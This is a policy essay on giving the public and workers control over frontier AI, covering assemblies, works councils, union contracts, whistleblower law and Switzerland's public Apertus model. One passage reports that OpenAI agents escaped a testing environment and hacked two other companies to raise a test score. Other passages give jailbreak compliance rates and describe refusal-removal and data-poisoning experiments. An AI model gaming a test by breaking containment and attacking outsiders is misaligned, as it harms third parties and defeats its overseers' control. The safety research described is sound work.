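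In 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, organised an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. Members met for four full days and made recommendations. The center's *AI, good servant, bad master* describes heavy use of AI alongside serious concern about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. The universities could publish the recommendations but couldn't require a government or an AI company to follow them.

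Companies have also asked the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. It later added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the rules for Claude. Participants had some influence on how the chatbot behaved but no say in whether Anthropic would build a more powerful one.

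An assembly can have more authority if a government commits to a next step, such as a referendum. After an Irish assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, the government held a referendum in 2018, and two-thirds of voters agreed. An assembly on AI could decide, for example, how much risk the public should accept in return for faster medical progress, and a regulator could apply that limit to each model. This would let people who bear the risk make the value judgment. The regulator would still have to estimate the risk, which nobody can yet do reliably for frontier AI.

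### What each design lacks

None of these designs clearly provides all four powers.

| Design | Access to internal tests | Independent technical staff | Authority to stop training or release | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed's public directors | Yes, as directors | A separate agency tests models, but the directors get no staff of their own | Yes, if they vote together | The plan doesn't say |
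| Purpose trusts in general | Only if the trust's terms require it | Only if the trust hires them | Usually indirect, through the directors | Depends on the trust's terms |
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | In principle, but it relied on managers | No | Yes, on paper | On paper, but not against a staff revolt |
| Anthropic's Trust | Through its directors, plus advance notice of some actions | Some trustees have safety expertise | Through its directors | Trustees choose their successors, but founders and employees can overrule them |
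| Citizens' assemblies so far | No | No, though experts brief them | No | Not needed, since members serve briefly |

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Congress could give public directors a budget for their own researchers and the right to question any employee without a manager present. It could also let them share the staff of El-Sayed's testing agency. Directors can't ask for a document they don't know exists, so employees who reported a hidden test result would need legal protection.

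### Capture, delay, expertise and leaks

Public directors could come to see the company's interests as their own, because they would spend their time with its managers and might hope for a job there later. El-Sayed would ban them from returning to any major technology company after their term, but that would also put off young AI researchers. Assembly members are harder to win over, because they serve briefly and lobbyists don't know in advance who they will be. But the organisers choose the question and the speakers. The Belgian Foreign Ministry chose the topic for Belgium's panel and ran the process, and a company that organised its own assembly could easily avoid awkward subjects.

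Boards and assemblies can also be too slow. A board that meets every few months can't respond to a model that is attacking a computer network today, and an assembly would take even longer. One solution is to let a safety officer stop a system immediately and require the board's approval to restart it, so that the system stays off if the board is slow or divided. This works less well when delay is dangerous, for example when a new model is needed to fix a security flaw in an old one.

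Critics of lay control are right that most voters can't judge whether a test for deceptive behavior is reliable, but neither can most corporate directors, including some of those now responsible for AI safety. Both groups can rely on experts, as long as the experts don't all work for the company. In a June 2026 policy blueprint, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and called for institutions that can evaluate frontier AI, but it would keep that public authority outside the company. An outside regulator might stay more independent than a public director, but it would usually learn about a dangerous project later.

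A company's test results are more likely to leak when more people see them. But directors rarely need the most dangerous details. They could see a summary while staff with security clearances checked the evidence behind it.

Anthropic's share sale adds a financial reason for secrecy. A failed safety test that delays a major model could move the company's share price, so anyone who learned of it early could profit by selling the stock. Directors of listed companies already handle such information under insider trading laws. An assembly of 60 people could discuss general rules in public, but it would be poorly suited to deciding whether to release a particular model.

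## What could workers decide about AI?

Nurses, warehouse staff and screenwriters increasingly have to work with AI systems or compete with them, and they can bargain over how their employers use them. The researchers and engineers at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse to build the next model. If the people AI affects most should decide, as Jacobin argues, the nurses and screenwriters have a stronger claim to decide than the engineers, though the engineers have much more power over catastrophic risk.

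### German works councils

Codetermination gives workers a legal right to share in their firm's decisions, through seats on its board or through a works council, a committee that the employees of a workplace elect. German works councils have unusually strong rights over new technology.

If an insurer wants its claims handlers to use an AI assistant that records every question they type, Germany's Works Constitution Act requires it to give the works council comprehensive information in good time. The council can then call in an outside expert. Before 2021, it had to show that it needed one, but the law now treats an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, according to *The implications of mobile working and artificial intelligence for works constitution law*, a guide by the law firm Luther. The employer pays, though the two sides still have to agree on the person and the fee.

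The council's strongest right concerns surveillance. An employer needs the council's consent to introduce technology that monitors workers' behavior or performance. CHRO Association's *German AI Works Toolkit*, a guide for employers, says this requirement covers any system capable of such monitoring. The insurer's assistant qualifies because its records show how fast each handler works, even if no manager plans to look at them. The council's rights are weaker on other matters. If AI changes the content of people's jobs, for example, the employer only has to inform and consult the council.

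If the insurer and the council can't agree about the assistant, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, at the insurer's expense. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on an independent chair or let the labor court choose one. If the first vote, held without the chair, is tied, the members discuss the dispute again and the chair joins the second vote. The committee might allow the assistant but require the insurer to delete its records after 30 days and keep them out of performance reviews. That decision binds both sides as if they had agreed to it, though a court can overturn it if the committee exceeded its powers.

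In return, works councils can't call strikes, although unions still can, and their members must keep confidential any trade secrets the employer shows them. A council that saw alarming test results at an AI developer couldn't simply publish them.

### What the Hamburg court allowed

A case in Hamburg showed how narrow the right over monitoring is. A medical technology company let its employees use ChatGPT at work through private accounts they paid for themselves, and it published guidelines for this use. The works council asked for an injunction to ban ChatGPT and other AI tools and to have the guidelines taken down (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024).

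The Hamburg Labor Court ruled against a works council in January 2024 in a dispute over employees' use of a chatbot. Bird & Bird's *Erstes Urteil zu Rechten des Betriebsrats bei Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz* explains that the court saw no risk of surveillance, because employees used the chatbot voluntarily and only through a web browser. The court also rejected the council's claims based on its rights over conduct at work and health protection.

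The council would probably have had a veto over the same chatbot if the company had provided the accounts and could read the records. The veto depends on whether a system can monitor employees and has little to do with its other capabilities. A works council at a German AI developer could therefore block software that timed researchers' keystrokes, but it couldn't use that right to block the training of a dangerous model.

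Public ownership could even weaken these rights. Germany has separate laws for staff councils in public agencies, and the federal one lacks the AI provisions that private-sector councils received in 2021 (Zöllner 2024, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*). Some observers have called for an amendment. A state laboratory would keep the private-sector rules if it were set up as an ordinary company, but not if it were set up as a public agency.

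The European Union's AI Act also requires employers to inform workers' representatives before putting a high-risk AI system into use, as Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) explains. Employers that fail to do so can be fined, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Germany's main union federation, the DGB, asks for new codetermination rules for AI in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026).

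### The Hollywood writers' agreements

American workers have no works councils, so they depend mostly on union contracts. The best-known contract covering AI is that of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers. The studios had offered only a yearly meeting about technology before WGA members went on strike in May 2023. The WGA (2023) credits the 148-day strike for the contract that followed.

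The agreement, WGA (2023), lets studios use AI but is meant to stop them from paying writers less because of it. Under its terms, AI isn't a writer and its output isn't "literary material". A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated script must tell the writer that AI generated it. If the studio asks the writer to rewrite that script, it must pay at least the minimum for an original screenplay, plus the usual supplement for starting with no assigned material. The AI script can't reduce the writer's credit. A writer may use AI with the studio's consent, but the studio can't require it.

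Under these terms, a studio can still generate a script, but it loses much of the saving from then hiring a person cheaply to fix it. This protects writers well as long as AI scripts need fixing. The fee for rewriting wouldn't matter much if a model could write a script that studios were happy to film unchanged.

The successor agreement runs until May 2030, keeps all of these protections, and adds a rule about AI training. The 2023 agreement had only reserved the guild's right to argue that using writers' work to train AI is prohibited. Under WGA (2026), a studio must notify the guild in writing if it sells an outside company a license to train a publicly available commercial AI system on writers' scripts. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the license, including any payment to writers, but it can't veto the license and payment isn't guaranteed. As worded, the rule doesn't cover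 licenses that a studio gives away, licenses to its own affiliates, or models that a studio trains only for internal use.

The guild has a better chance of influencing training through the courts. WGA's *Know Your Rights* lists two briefs from October 2026 in which the guild's western and eastern branches supported The New York Times and the other plaintiffs against Microsoft and OpenAI. If the plaintiffs win and developers need permission to train on copyrighted work, data will cost more. That might slow training a little, but it could also leave fewer companies developing frontier AI, because the richest could pay most easily.

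Other American unions have gone further on automation itself. The contract that dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified in February 2025 continues a ban on fully automated terminals. Legislators have offered workers less. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, a California bill that would have stopped employers from firing or disciplining people based solely on an automated system's decision. A bipartisan bill that Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the following month would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI, but wouldn't let workers contest them.

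### Why none of this reaches training

Even people who want workers to design AI systems mostly exclude frontier models. In the 1970s, Scandinavian unions and researchers began designing workplace computer systems together so that skilled workers could control the new tools. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) proposes reviving that approach for AI in schools, farms and factories. But it applies the approach largely to systems built on finished models, because training a frontier model involves costs that "no community-based process can realistically overcome". It also cites research showing that most public participation in AI projects comes after developers have made the main design decisions.

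Workers who bargain over how their employers deploy AI might slow gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because employers and governments no longer need their work. A contract that keeps people in charge of decisions at an insurer or a port preserves some of their influence and gives governments time to respond. But only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. A company that agrees to automate slowly may also lose business to one that doesn't, and its workers would then lose the jobs the contract protected.

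### Does codetermination slow companies down?

Economists long worried that companies would invest less if workers had more power. A factory is hard to move, so workers with seats on the board could wait until it was finished and then demand higher wages. If the same thing happened at AI companies, codetermination (giving workers seats on the board) might slow frontier AI development by making data centers a worse investment.

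In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this using a sudden change in German law. Until August 1994, stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee managers. The reform abolished this rule for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but most older ones had to keep it. The economists compared corporations founded shortly before and after the cutoff. They made the same comparison among similar companies of another legal type, which the reform didn't affect, to separate the effect of the rule from general differences between older and newer firms.

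Companies with workers on the board invested more. They had roughly 40 percent more fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, though the estimate is imprecise. They also outsourced less of their production. Jäger and his colleagues found no increase in wages relative to similar firms and no clear effect on profits. They suggest that regular contact between workers and owners made it easier to agree on long-term investments.

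Later research found smaller effects. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers representation at companies with at least 150 employees. The law slightly improved productivity and the companies' chances of survival but did little for job quality. In a 2022 review of the evidence, Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer concluded that codetermination has zero or small positive effects on workers and firms, partly because the laws give workers little real authority. Even in Germany's largest companies, where workers hold half the seats on the supervisory board, the chair usually comes from the shareholders' side and can break a tie.

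Works councils may have more effect on technology. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) used a 2016 survey of German workplaces and found less digital technology in those with a works council. The pattern reversed where many employees did physically demanding work, perhaps because those workers had more to gain from machines. The study measured digital technology in general, before companies had chatbots. The DGB itself says reliable studies of AI's effects on German workers and workplaces are rare.

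The German companies in the 1994 study were small and far less able to harm outsiders than an AI developer is. Still, the findings give little reason to hope that workers on the board would slow frontier AI. Workers usually want their company to grow, and in an AI company growth means more chips and larger training runs. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, first introduced in 2018, would let employees elect at least 40 percent of the directors at very large American corporations. On a board of seven, like Anthropic's, that means at least three seats. The employees voting would be people who work on the company's models, and many of them own its stock.

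### The staff who brought Altman back

Employees of a frontier AI company have reversed a major decision at least once. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as CEO, staff signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless every director resigned and the company reinstated Altman and its president, Greg Brockman.

In their letter, the employees accused the directors of lacking competence, judgment and care for the company's mission. They also complained that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with that mission, and they treated this as proof that the board was unfit. The directors' position was defensible for a nonprofit whose purpose was to make AI benefit humanity, since closing the company might sometimes be the safest choice.

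The employees also had money at stake, because the firing threatened a planned sale of some of their equity to investors. Loyalty and anger at a badly explained decision surely mattered too, and some people probably signed because everyone around them had. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to fire Altman and then signed the letter asking for his return.

Equity gives employees a reason to oppose delay even when they worry about safety. Suppose an engineer owns $4 million of her company's stock and thinks six months of extra testing would reduce its value by 10 percent. She would expect the delay to cost her $400,000. If she also thinks a rival will release an equally dangerous model in the meantime, she would expect to lose the money without anyone being safer.

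### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies said in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the employees asked for the technical and political tools to slow down if that becomes necessary, but didn't call for a pause. They asked for help because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

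The statement came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. Altman said afterward that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

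The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it was published, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324. Sutskever, who now runs his own AI company, signed this letter too.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the open letter's signatories included senior executives, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories addressed the US government and didn't threaten to stop working, so the letter was not a confrontation between staff and management. Yet 267 of the first day's signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They may have had many reasons, but some employees evidently felt uneasy about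 putting their names to even a statement that their bosses supported.

The 2023 letter was much more forceful because its signatories threatened to leave. A similar threat over safety would be more specific than anything in "Pacing the Frontier". For example, employees could say they wouldn't work on a model more capable than today's until outside experts had tested the company's controls. If researchers at several companies made the same commitment, no company could gain much by hiring people who had walked out of another. But developers in other countries could still pull ahead, and a company could try to continue with the employees who hadn't signed.

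### Protests over military work

Google's staff have shown that protests can change a company's decisions for a while. In 2018 several thousand employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that promise, and it has since accepted a Pentagon AI contract.

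During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the two companies were reportedly negotiating to take the arrangement that Anthropic had refused. Such letters can matter when a company's competitors are tempted to accept terms it has refused. If employees at all three companies had refused to do the work, the Pentagon would have had no comparable company to turn to, but a petition doesn't commit its signers to refuse.

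A union could make a refusal last longer, because it has money, lawyers and members who have agreed to act together. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 people at Google DeepMind in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, largely because of Google's military business. In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union has organised Google employees since 2021, but it doesn't represent a majority and can't make the company negotiate a general contract.

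Even a recognized American union would have trouble bargaining over AI safety. Federal law makes employers negotiate over pay, hours and working conditions, but courts generally let managers decide what a company makes. A union at Anthropic could insist on bargaining over the effects of AI on its members' jobs, but the company could refuse to discuss whether to train a more powerful model. Workers who went on strike over a danger to the public, rather than to themselves at work, might not have legal protection from being fired.

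### Protecting whistleblowers

One employee who discloses the right document can sometimes achieve more than a petition with a thousand signatures. People living near the Hanford nuclear site had to wait decades for the government's records, but an employee who reported a hidden safety failure could give a regulator or a public director the same kind of information in days.

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later warned about AGI being trained in secret, refused to sign although he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements, Altman apologized and OpenAI said it wouldn't enforce them. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced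 Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies for anonymous ways to report dangers to directors, regulators and independent experts.

California has put part of that request into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing some employees for reporting a serious catastrophic danger to the authorities. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer on a product team who noticed a falsified test might have to rely on weaker general laws.

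Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect a wider group, including contractors, and would cover reports of legal violations and of failures to respond to a serious danger from AI. The second category matters because much of what could go wrong at an AI company isn't yet illegal.

Whistleblower protections are among the safest of the workers' remedies because they don't spread models or concentrate power. An employee can report a failed test to a regulator without revealing how to build the model. But the protections work only if the person who receives the report can act on it, and they do little about a flaw that no test has found, because nobody knows to report it.

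### What happens when companies need fewer workers?

People who would rather rely on workers than on governments can point to a long record of workers refusing to cooperate. Google's engineers pushed the company to leave Project Maven, and a screenwriters' strike stopped much of Hollywood's production for five months. Employers gave way because they couldn't easily replace so many people at once.

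AI could take away the power that workers have over AI companies. OpenAI's staff were able to defeat their board in 2023 because nobody else could have run the company's research. If AI systems did most of that research, a company could lose 700 of 770 employees and continue training its next model. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" expect AI research to become much more automated, so they may gradually lose their own ability to stop it just as the models become more dangerous.

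That is a good reason for workers to use their power early, while a threat to leave still matters, and to turn some of that power into legal rights. A works council can veto monitoring even if the employer could manage without the workers who elected it. But even this right requires a workforce, because German law provides for works councils only in workplaces with at least five permanent employees.

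A law could also require companies to keep people in certain jobs even when machines could do the work. American nuclear plants must have federally licensed operators on duty in the control room, no matter how much of the plant is automated. Congress could similarly forbid a large training run unless licensed safety engineers at the company had approved it and remained able to stop it. The engineers would need protection from dismissal, and pay that didn't depend on the company's share price. They would also need enough time and computing power to check what the AI systems were doing, and that checking will become harder as those systems do more of the research.

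## Can public laboratories and cooperatives build useful models, and how safe are they?

A government that can't change AI companies from inside could build its own model. Sanders and Schneier prefer this approach, called the AI public option, to a public stake in the companies.

A public model would compete with private ones, much as a government health plan competes with private insurers. Suppose a state offers a free chatbot that carries no advertising, keeps no record of conversations and discloses what text it learned from. If it is nearly as good as ChatGPT, some people will switch, and OpenAI may have to offer similar privacy to win them back. The public model can create this pressure without winning most of the market, provided it is good enough that people would switch to it.

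Competition of this kind should work better for privacy than for catastrophic risk. A user who cares about privacy benefits directly from a service that protects it. The same user gains almost nothing from choosing a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon, and may be annoyed if its safeguards block harmless questions. A public model with strong safeguards could therefore lose customers to a private company's model with weaker ones.

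A public laboratory could still influence safety through the government that owns it. If the laboratory showed that a precaution was affordable, companies would find it harder to tell lawmakers that it was impossible. The government could also refuse to buy from companies that didn't take the same precaution.

### Why publishing a model isn't enough

The cheapest public option would be to train a model, publish it and let other people run it. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* that this would leave most people with nothing they could use. A published model is a large file that somebody has to load onto expensive chips, keep running as a service and connect to search engines and other tools. They compare a published model to a library whose books are free but whose catalog is so large that readers have to hire a guide.

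Commercial services also improve by learning from their users' conversations, but the developers of an open model see little of that information when hundreds of organisations run separate copies. And companies can withdraw free access, as Alibaba did in April 2026 with its programming tool, Qwen Code.

Tan and colleagues want public money to cover hosting, further training and upkeep, and want publicly accountable institutions to run the service. They argue for this partly on safety grounds, saying that openly released models are often less safe than closed ones because testing and monitoring need steady funding that volunteers can't provide. Tan works for the Public AI Network, which promotes this idea, but the point about upkeep is hard to dispute.

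The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, already runs public models on a small scale, free of charge, using computing power donated from several countries. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, recommends it as one of the easiest ways to try Apertus, Switzerland's public model. But because the computing power is donated, a school or hospital that relied on the service would want it to have more dependable funding.

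### How Switzerland built Apertus

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The first version, released on September 2, 2025 (Swisscom, 2025), includes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the project's technical report, explains how the team built both. The team published the models, the training code and the tools to recreate the training data.

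The team trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in 1,811 languages. About 40 percent of the text was not in English. All the text came from openly available sources, and the team tried to respect website owners' wishes by checking robots.txt, a file that many sites use to tell automated programs which pages they may copy. The team removed any site that had barred AI companies' programs as of January 2025, including copies made as early as 2013, before the owner had objected. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the rest. Where the team found no such file, it treated the text as usable, so an author whose book someone else had posted online would have had no say.

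The team also replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and in nine languages it removed the 5 percent of documents that a classifier rated most toxic.

To stop Apertus from reciting its training data, the team changed how the model was trained. Developers normally train a model to predict every token in a text. The Apertus team skipped about 2 percent of these predictions, and skipped the same ones whenever an identical passage came up again, which left gaps in any passage the model might otherwise have memorized. To test this, the team planted extracts from old books in the training data up to 128 times, and found that Apertus could recite them no better than extracts it had never seen. The method failed for some famous texts, including Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, because they appear online in many slightly different layouts, so the skipped tokens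 differed from one copy to the next.

Training the large Apertus model took about 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) on Alps, a public supercomputer. Renting the chips at $2.50 an hour would cost about $15 million, not counting salaries, experiments or failed runs. The team estimates that training used 6.74 × 10^24 computing operations. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives a similar 6.3 × 10^24 for 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Both figures are below the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders bill. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4 in 2025, more than 70 times as many as Apertus.

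### How good is it?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with other models that anyone can download, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OLMo 2. OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that also publishes the model's training data.

| Test (percent correct) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
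| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming, best of ten attempts (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |

Apertus scored only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing on GPQA, whose questions have four possible answers. It was much stronger in its specialty, translating between German and Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, better than Llama did.

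Openness explains some of the gap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that giving up some data affects a model's performance. But OLMo 2, which is also fully open and less than half the size of Apertus, beat it on three of the four tests. The Swiss team had not yet used the extra reinforcement learning that other developers use to improve mathematics and programming. The team said a tight schedule had also kept it from testing some training settings properly.

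The three institutions released Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026, according to CSCS (2026). Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the new version's documentation, reports that the developers trained the large model on another 2 trillion tokens. Apertus 1.5 can also interpret images and sound, and has an optional mode for reasoning before it answers. The team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027.

Some organisations already find Apertus useful. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses it to search years of cantonal parliament debates for contradictions between what politicians said and what they later did. Swissinfo reports over four million downloads, though Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knows of only about 70 outside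 deployments.

Federico Magnolfi, whose company Artificialy builds services on Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That is sensible for a university project with a modest budget, but it means Apertus can't provide the competition that the public option requires in the markets that matter most to OpenAI and Anthropic.

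### Other countries' models

The Dutch government gave €13.5 million to GPT-NL, a model that the research organisation TNO is developing with the country's forensic institute and the computing cooperative SURF. Its developers have negotiated with news publishers for permission to use their archives, a stricter approach than the Swiss one of using anything whose owner hasn't objected.

Spain's ALIA model, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, has 40 billion parameters. The government launched it in January 2025 and announced trials in the tax agency and in the diagnosis of heart failure.

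Singapore put S$70 million into a national program that includes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore trained the first models itself but later adapted models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and more recently Apertus. Adapting a model is much cheaper than training one from scratch, and it gives Singapore better performance in languages that American companies neglect, but it leaves the public laboratory dependent on other developers to keep publishing good models.

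Tan and colleagues think Europe split its public computing power among so many national projects that none had enough to train a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, now has more than 10 million GPU-hours on four large public systems, roughly what the Swiss team would need to train Apertus again, allowing for interruptions. Tan and colleagues, one of whom receives funding through OpenEuroLLM, call the group's models so far "unremarkable" compared with Qwen and DeepSeek.

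### What the Swiss taught Apertus to refuse

The Apertus team first trained the model on about 4.2 million examples of good answers. The team then had other AI systems grade possible answers to further questions, and trained Apertus to favor the higher-graded ones.

The team used a "Swiss AI Charter" it had written to grade answers to about 73,000 prompts on contested moral and political subjects. The charter has 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. One requires AI to leave final decisions to people and forbids it to seek power or try to preserve itself. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the charter, even though the project was meant to reduce Switzerland's dependence on foreign companies.

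The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter. On average, 97 percent of those with an opinion on an article agreed with it. This is unsurprising, because few people would object to principles such as "Preventing Harm". The respondents also had no part in writing the articles, although the team plans to open the charter to wider participation. A citizens' assembly could do more by deciding what the model should do when two principles conflict.

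HarmBench, a standard test, measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. Apertus 70B complied with about 10 percent of direct requests and 36 percent of those that used tricks known as jailbreaks. Its overall rate of 32 percent was lower than Llama's 39 percent but much higher than Qwen2.5 72B's 11 percent. Other public models also complied less often than Apertus, with rates of 8 percent for the EU-funded EuroLLM-22B and 14.5 percent for the Barcelona center's small Salamandra model. These figures don't prove that the other developers were more careful, because a weak model can get a good score simply by being unable to produce a harmful answer.

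The Swiss team chose not to work on resistance to jailbreaks. It reasoned that anyone who downloads a model can train the refusals out of it, and that organisations offering it to the public should add their own filters. The first point is correct, but the second leaves much of the safety work to people like the editors at Bajour, who have fewer resources for it than two technical universities.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

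An appendix of the Apertus technical report contains the tests most relevant to catastrophic risk. The team removed the model's refusals and checked whether it could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapon from household materials. Removing the refusals was the right approach because anyone can modify the model. Apertus produced fragments of instructions that might look credible to the public, but nothing more useful than what people could quickly find elsewhere. It also failed to recognize procedures that experts know to be dangerous.

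The team ran similar checks on military tactics and on propaganda in languages with few speakers. It found that Apertus's resistance to medical misinformation weakened in less common languages, but didn't consider this a reason to delay the release. HarmBench includes requests for help with cybercrime, but mainly tests whether a model will help. The appendix describes no comparable test of how well Apertus could break into computer systems.

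The testers belonged to the project. In their account, they name no outside laboratory and don't specify what result would have made them withhold the model. They say only that they found nothing that "would have warranted the delay of the model release".

The team hoped that Apertus would be safe because it had never learned dangerous information. But its toxicity filter screened for prejudice, violence and abuse, so a technical article about a pathogen could easily pass through. Apertus was probably harmless mostly because it was weak at science.

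That protection will weaken as the model improves. The documentation for Apertus 1.5 lists a test called WMDP, which has multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. When the team released the model, it promised to publish its test results in a technical report "in the coming weeks", but anyone could already download the model after giving an email address and accepting a usage policy. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside evaluation of the team's public summary of its training data, gave the summary 87 out of 100 for transparency.

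### How this compares with the frontier companies

Frontier companies test for dangerous abilities in much more depth. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model's help and others with only the internet. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would give serious help, so it released it with tighter security and with filters meant to block help with such weapons.

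Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that describes which model abilities would require stronger protections. Outside bodies, including the British government's AI Security Institute, test some of their models before release. The companies still write these rules, judge whether they have followed them, and have the power to weaken them later. But outsiders can compare what a company did with what it said it would do.

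It would be unfair to expect all this from the Swiss team. A model that does little better than chance on graduate-level science doesn't need the same examination as Claude, and a university can't afford one for every release. But a public laboratory could adopt a simple rule in proportion to the risk. It could remove the refusals from each new model, as the Swiss already do, and let outside experts compare it with the best models already available for download. If the new model gave much more help with weapons or hacking, the laboratory would keep it on its own servers instead of publishing it. The laboratory should adopt this rule before it has a model that might fail the comparison, because the developers will be under pressure to publish once they have spent the money.

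Public models can also contribute to safety in ways that most private ones can't. The Swiss team published copies of Apertus from different stages of training, so researchers can study when a behavior appeared. It also planted a few corrupted examples in the training data to study data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model by altering the text it learns from. Tan and colleagues describe an American project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, that lets researchers examine and alter the internal workings of large published models without owning the computers needed to run them.

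### A cooperative that reads old handwriting

Some critics would rather not rely on governments at all, and cooperatives are one alternative. The members of READ-COOP, a cooperative based in Innsbruck, Austria, together own and run Transkribus, an AI service that turns scans of handwritten documents into searchable text.

An EU research project with about €8 million in funding developed much of the program, and in 2019 the people behind it founded the cooperative to keep the program going after the grant ended. READ-COOP has more than 200 members, mostly archives, libraries and universities. It is a European Cooperative Society, a legal form in which each member normally has one vote regardless of how many shares it owns. It charges for the pages it processes and reinvests its profits.

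An archive with 50,000 letters in the same difficult script can transcribe a few dozen pages by hand, train a specialized model on them, and use it to transcribe the rest. It can then share the model with other archives. The cooperative's members supply much of the training data as well as the money, and they want roughly the same thing from the service.

READ-COOP has never had to decide whether to give up a valuable product because it might be dangerous, since a misread letter may annoy a historian but can't hurt millions of people. A cooperative of hospitals or software companies might find that decision as hard as any other owner would, because its members would be voting to deny themselves a useful tool.

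Training costs keep cooperatives out of frontier AI. If 250 members shared the estimated $15 million for Apertus's main training run, each would owe $60,000 for a model well behind the best. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments due within a year come to about $70 billion, or $280 million per member. Some of that money is for serving customers, but training a frontier model alone would still be far beyond an archive's budget. A cooperative can't easily raise the money from investors either, because it can offer them little control.

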